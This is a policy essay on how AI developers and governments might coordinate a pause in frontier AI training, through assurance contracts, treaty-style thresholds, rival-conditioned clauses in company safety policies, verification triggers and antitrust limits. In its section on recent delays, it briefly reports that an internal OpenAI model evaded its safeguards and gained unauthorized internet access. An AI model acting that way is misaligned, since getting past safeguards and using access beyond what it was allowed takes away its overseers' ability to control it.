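Plan A lets computing power grow while holding back methods, because neither government could be sure of finding every chip. Astral Codex Ten says the two sides could track about 98.5 percent of existing chips. A secret project could use the other 1.5 percent, along with any method the open projects had published. In the discussion of a follow-up post, *additional research for plan a*, the plan's defenders reply that a secret project would get new algorithms but not new chips. If the declared stock doubled every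 year and the hidden stock stayed the same, the hidden share would fall to about 0.05 percent after five years.

Open research would also make rules on methods easier to enforce. In the Planned Obsolescence post *total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, argues that outsiders could check whether a company was following a rule, and that researchers at rival companies would have the knowledge and motive to complain. But companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Another large part of that lead comes from chips, and the post predicts that this part would shrink too, because Plan A regulates competition over computing power. The post describes a more limited system of outside auditors as the likelier outcome.

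If computing power doubled every year for five years, the parties would resume the race with 32 times as much as they had at the start. Destroying data centers would remove that increase, but followers would still know the methods they had read about. If the agreement then collapsed, the United States would regain its old advantage in chips but not in methods.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that each country could cripple the other's economy and might do so for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China could gain from mutual destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips. The warning signs would also be more ambiguous than a missile launch detected by radar, because the evidence of a dangerous AI program would come from experts, who often disagree. The critique also says the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In one scene from the plan,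 a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in AI that learns on the job, regulators in the two countries disagree about the danger, and their leaders settle the matter with shouting and threats. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated adding more structure and would welcome a better procedure, but that even the loose arrangement would be better than no deal.

That gap matters for catch-up because a ban on a particular method usually favors one side, and the side that would benefit most from the method has the strongest reason to call it safe.

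Plan A also bans further advanced open-weight models. Anyone who downloads published weights gets the finished model's capabilities, while making much use of published methods requires a large stock of chips. Kokotajlo told the critic that the plan would still work reasonably well without this ban.

One contributor to the plan guesses that an alternative, restricting chips while letting methods improve slowly, would in many cases gain 15 to 30 years on its own. The follow-up post agrees that this version would be easier to enforce, but followers could still catch up as methods spread.

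### The case for letting rivals draw level

Supporters of Plan A have three reasons to welcome convergence. First, if every developer has the same methods and can see what the others are doing, none can expect to build a private lead, so they have less to gain from cutting corners in a race. Second, parity spreads power. Kokotajlo fears a world in which a few executives or one president control the only advanced AI, and prefers one in which companies in several countries sell equivalent products. Third, parity gives China a reason to sign. Astral Codex Ten observes that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

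The opposing view is that a lead is useful for safety. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead over China to allow more time to manage risks and to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. That leverage helps only if the United States eventually uses it to make a deal.

A stronger objection comes from game theory. In both Gan's model and Roussel and colleagues', close rivals are more tempted to cheat. Parity therefore removes the reason to race only if other countries can detect cheating and respond before the cheater benefits. Plan A is meant to ensure this through open research and the threat to destroy data centers. A common cap with slow inspections would create the same parity without that protection, and might leave both sides less secure than when one was clearly ahead.

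Equal AI would not guarantee equal power either. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 percent a year and a Chinese one growing by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much. To prevent such a gap, Plan A would confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all the parties monitor, so keeping the rivals equally powerful would require controls on much more than AI training.

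The United States and China may also both reject the terms. Friedman argues that Plan A tries to attract China with access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier, and that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. According to the critique of Plan A, China trails by perhaps eight months in AI but leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other technologies, so its leaders may doubt that they need such an intrusive deal to avoid defeat. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind usually does.

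His reply holds for a deal that lets the weaker side catch up, but a freeze would lock that side into second place. Under a deal based on parity, the country that expects to win gives up the most. Both countries are therefore most likely to sign when neither is confident of staying ahead, or when both fear the technology more than they fear each other.

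## Promises to pause that bind only if rivals join

Even a well-designed cap achieves nothing if every developer waits for the others to accept it first. An assurance contract addresses this problem by binding its signers only once enough others have signed. Crowdfunding sites work the same way when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose five developers are at or near the frontier, and a contract to pause takes effect when four have signed. The first three to sign keep training as before. Until a fourth signs, signing has few downsides for a company beyond legal fees and any disadvantage from revealing that it is willing to stop. Once a fourth signs, all four must stop. If fewer than four have signed by an agreed date, the signatures lapse.

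In an invented example, five developers each decide whether to pause. A developer that pauses loses 5 units in sales and competitive position, but its pause also reduces the shared danger by an amount worth 2 units to each of the five. A developer that paused alone would therefore lose 3 units overall, while a pause by all five would leave each of them 5 units better off.

| Other developers that pause or sign | Pausing without a contract | Signing the contract | Refusing to sign |
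|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

*One developer's payoff, compared with a race in which nobody pauses. The contract needs four signatures.*

The contract removes the fear of stopping alone, because a signer has to pause only if at least three others do too. If three developers have already signed, a fourth gets 3 units by signing and nothing by refusing. Once four have signed, the fifth gets 8 units by refusing and 5 by signing, because it can keep training while benefiting from the safety that the others' pause provides.

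The example also overstates the contract's benefits, because it assumes that the fifth developer's progress does the others no harm. If that developer used the pause to overtake the four signers, and this left each signer worse off by more than 3 units, all four would have done better to keep racing. The result therefore depends heavily on who stays out, since four signers pausing for one year can tolerate a holdout that needs two years to catch up, but not one that was in second place.

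If the contract required all five developers to sign, none could gain by staying out while the others paused, because the pause would not happen without every signature. But any one developer could then block the contract.

### Paying signers if the contract fails

An assurance contract can also fail because each developer expects the others not to sign and so sees nothing to gain by signing. In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organizer promise to pay everyone who signed if too few sign for the contract to take effect. A developer that expects the contract to fail then has a reason to sign, and if enough developers reason this way, the contract takes effect and the organizer pays nothing. When every signature is required, signing is the best choice whatever the others do, which is why Tabarrok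 called the contract dominant.

If the contract needs only four of the five developers to sign, the payment does much less to bring in the last one. Suppose the five decide simultaneously and without consulting each other. In one equilibrium, each signs with a probability of 80 percent, because a signer is then as likely to be one of exactly four, when every signature is needed, as one of five. The contract takes effect 74 percent of the time. Paying each signer of a failed contract 1 unit raises this only to 77 percent.

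In theory, even a tiny payment to signers if the contract fails rules out the outcome in which nobody signs, but in practice the payment has to exceed what a developer loses by signing. A government or foundation could promise each signer $100 million, and would owe at most $300 million, since the contract fails only if three or fewer developers sign. For Anthropic, $100 million was little more than half a day's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Guaranteed government purchases would also work. Extra chips would be a poor choice, because developers would receive them just when the attempt to stop the race had failed.

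### Fear and temptation in the laboratory

In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986), Dawes, Orbell and colleagues tested the two motives separately. They put strangers in groups of seven and gave each person $5. If enough members gave up the money (three in some groups, five in others), everyone in the group received $10, including those who had kept their $5. One version promised refunds to people who gave to a group that failed, which removed the fear of giving for nothing. In another, keeping the $5 brought no advantage if the group succeeded, which removed the temptation to let others pay.

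In the basic game, about 60 percent of people gave. The guarantee raised that share only slightly, while removing the temptation raised it to about 90 percent. An assurance contract is a money-back guarantee, so this result suggests that such contracts address the less important of the two motives.

Refunds helped more in the experiments reported in *Voluntary Provision of Threshold Public Goods with Continuous Contributions* (1999). Cadsby and Maynes had groups of ten play repeatedly and let people give any part of their money. A refund helped the groups reach their target, especially when it was high. A pause that needs four of five developers also has a high target, so a refund may matter more there than the earlier experiment implies.

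In *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021), Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested bonuses paid to contributors if a fundraising campaign failed. The bonuses raised the success rate by half or more. Paying only early contributors worked as well as paying everyone and cost less. For a pause, this suggests reserving the bonus for the first one or two developers to sign.

In all these games, the players know the target. *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) examined what happens when they don't. Each member of a group of ten had 20 chips and could contribute any number of them. If the group contributed fewer than 150 of its 200 chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the players could propose targets and make non-binding pledges.

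Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the target was 150 chips. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, groups typically contributed fewer than 100, too few to reach even the lowest possible target. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible targets and found that cooperation recovered abruptly once the range was small enough.

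A contract for an AI pause can state exactly how many developers must sign for it to take effect. But nobody knows at what capability AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, or how many careless developers it takes to cause a disaster. If executives behave like the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, they will struggle to agree to stop "before it is too late" but find it easier to agree on a specific limit, even an arbitrary one.

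It is doubtful that companies would behave like the students. The students risked a few euros, and the players in these games were mostly alike. Companies risk billions, differ in strength, employ lawyers and will meet again. More importantly, a free rider in the experiments keeps some money but does not overtake anyone. The games therefore leave out the fear of being overtaken, which makes leaders reluctant to pause, and probably overstate how well a contract would work when an able rival refuses to sign. They are better evidence about which features of a contract help than about its chance of success.

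### Treaties that wait for enough members

Many treaties are assurance contracts between governments, which take effect only once enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986. The consumption requirement prevented small consumers from binding themselves while the main producers carried on. The protocol took effect on January 1, 1989, the earliest date its text allowed, with members responsible for more than four-fifths of consumption.

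The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from nonmembers within a year, and later restrictions covered exports and products that contained the chemicals. As more countries joined, nonmembers had fewer places to buy and sell, which made free riding less attractive. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do so, and every country eventually joined.

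This success is weaker evidence about the fear of stopping alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent by cutting its own use, even if no other country followed. American companies were also developing substitutes to sell. A leading AI developer that expects a large loss from stopping alone needs the threshold much more than the United States did.

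The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the risk of making a commitment depend on every rival joining. It takes effect only when 44 listed countries have ratified it. These countries took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time, so the list includes every government whose absence the others feared. India objected to the list and refused to sign. Pakistan and North Korea have not signed either. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Nearly 180 countries had ratified the treaty by then, but it had still not taken effect.

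The treaty has been of some use even without entering into force. Its monitoring network operates, and most countries with nuclear weapons have stopped testing. But they stopped voluntarily, without the on-site inspections that the treaty would provide.

A threshold can also give a late signer great bargaining power. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by countries with 55 percent of the industrialized world's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to join, the treaty could not reach that share without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. China would have similar power over any AI pause whose threshold could not be met without it.

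For AI, a threshold based on share would probably work better than a count or a list of names, because four developers could sign while a fifth that owns the most chips stays out. A share of the world's AI computing power would be the closest equivalent to the ozone treaty's share of consumption, though governments would first have to agree on who owns how much.

Trade measures would be harder to copy. Washington already withholds its best chips from China, so it can't threaten to withhold them again.

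### What companies have promised about rivals

AI companies' safety policies contain conditions about competitors. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an emergency if, for instance, a rogue state was scaling up AI recklessly.

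Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, the July 2026 revision, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen," which means Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected rivals to ignore safety.

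In place of the old commitment, the policy has three clauses about competitors:

1. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections and will delay its own work until it does.
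3. If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Under the first clause, Anthropic's restraint ends when rivals catch up, and the second clause applies only if those rivals are cautious too. Neither covers a close race in which some rival is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and one careless company is enough to keep the second clause from applying, because it requires good behavior from every competitor at Anthropic's level. The test-ban treaty's list has the same weakness. Yet a commitment would be most useful in this kind of race. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the situation is common.

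Anthropic can still pause when no clause requires it to, as it made explicit in an April revision (Anthropic, 2026). This freedom is useful to cautious managers, but a rival can't rely on it when deciding whether to stop.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise is unusual because a rival's lead would make OpenAI stop rather than speed up, though OpenAI decides which projects share its values.

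Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, judge that relaxing the requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's previous policy had a similar provision. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It describes its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and says the company's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

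Release clauses like these could lead companies to lower their safeguards one after another. If one company does so because a rival has, a third may cite both. OpenAI's requirement to announce any change limits this risk somewhat, since critics can check whether the rival did what OpenAI says it did.

The companies' recent delays didn't depend on rivals. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model evaded its safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic's six-week delay had no condition about competitors either. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. So far, companies have attached conditions about rivals to promises that might set them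 back more than a short delay would.

### An event, a verifier and a deadline

A reciprocity trigger is a clause that starts, tightens or ends one party's restraint depending on what another party does. President Kennedy used one in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The promise did not require a Soviet signature, and the two governments agreed on a partial test ban within two months. It was credible partly because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests.

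Anthropic's clauses depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which is much harder to observe. A model qualifies when it reaches the policy's threshold for automated research, for example because AI has helped double the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes Anthropic's trouble applying this test to itself. In August the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

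In November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model did not appear to meet the threshold. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. But a competitor whose pause depended on this threshold would not have known whether to stop in July, in November or later. Anthropic also withheld some of the evidence because publishing it could help other developers move faster. Fear of rivals catching up can thus lead developers to withhold the information they need to trust each other.

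Starting a training run above a stated number of FLOP would be a better trigger, because it either happens or doesn't. A public release is even easier to see but comes too late because, as Fudenberg and Koh found, a cheater can build its lead in secret first.

Someone has to confirm that a run above the limit has begun. The outside evaluators Anthropic has given access could do this with little effort, since they would have only that one question to answer. They would need permission to tell competitors the answer, and every signer would need evaluators with the same access. Governments would have to provide equivalent verification between the United States and China.

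A workable trigger also needs dates, so that developers know when an unfilled contract lapses, how soon after the event each must act, and when the pause ends unless they renew it. Anthropic's delay runs until January but will continue if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety, Ortutay reports. That suits a company acting alone, but a competitor could not plan a matching pause around it. Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and may offer firmer terms there.

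### Developers that never sign

Some open-weight developers would refuse any contract, so the signers need to decide in advance what to do as those developers catch up. The simplest rule lets all signers resume once an outsider's model comes within a set margin of the best models they had when they paused. Open weights make this easy to verify, because anyone can download the model and test it.

Measurement error shortens the pause this rule allows. In the invented example used for Gan's formula, a follower starts 12 points behind a halted leader and catches up in 12 months. If the signers need three months to resume work, they should be free to do so after nine months, when the gap falls to 1.5 points. That gap is about 0.9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores rise more slowly. But the confidence interval for Kimi K3 reached 2.4 points above its estimated score. To be reasonably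 sure of not acting too late, the signers would have to resume work at a measured gap of about 3.3 points on the index, which the follower would reach after only four months. Testing the follower's model more thoroughly would narrow the interval and allow a longer pause.

The clause could also release the signers only partly, allowing them to match the best model outside the contract but not surpass it. In the same example, an outsider with nobody ahead to learn from gains 0.4 points a month. Signers that only kept level with it would advance just as slowly, and none would fall behind. If the outsider's own research were faster, the signers would have to move faster too.

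A matching rule works only if the signers can tell how capable an outsider's model is before that model harms them. The rule would not protect them from a developer that kept its best model secret, and it could suit an open-weight developer that wanted to set the pace for everyone.

### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that sign such a contract could be breaking US law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to delay better products looks like one. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini made this argument when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court on September 18, 2026. According to the Associated Press, they say the companies agreed to slow down and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. As evidence, they cite the executives' public endorsements of Amodei's proposal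 on September 12 and the July petition signed by senior employees.

The plaintiffs object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," but not to a company that slows down on its own or to companies that ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Precedent helps the defendants somewhat, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need more than parallel behavior to allege a conspiracy. Public statements of support for an essay may not amount to an agreement.

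An assurance contract would be much harder to defend under antitrust law, because each signer's promise explicitly depends on the others'. A good motive might not protect the signers. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider the society's argument that price competition would make buildings unsafe. Even a one-sided offer carries some risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a call with investors to signal that it would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival did the same.

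The possibility of antitrust lawsuits weakens the main attraction of an assurance contract, which is that signers risk almost nothing until enough others have joined. Developers could be sued over the agreement itself, before any pause begins, and successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their damages. The first signer would take on that risk without knowing whether the pause would ever happen.

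Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman's view that OpenAI need not wait for a waiver is compatible with this request, because a company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without consulting anyone, but can't safely negotiate a joint halt without one. Taken literally, a waiver for conversations would not cover a binding agreement to stop training. It would also have no force in Europe, which has its own competition laws. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude.

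Legislation would avoid most of these difficulties. The AI Futures Project suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation before any international agreement. Congress could write such a law to limit American developers only once China, or a stated share of the world's computing power, was subject to matching limits. The companies would then not need an agreement with one another, and Hawley's objection would not apply.
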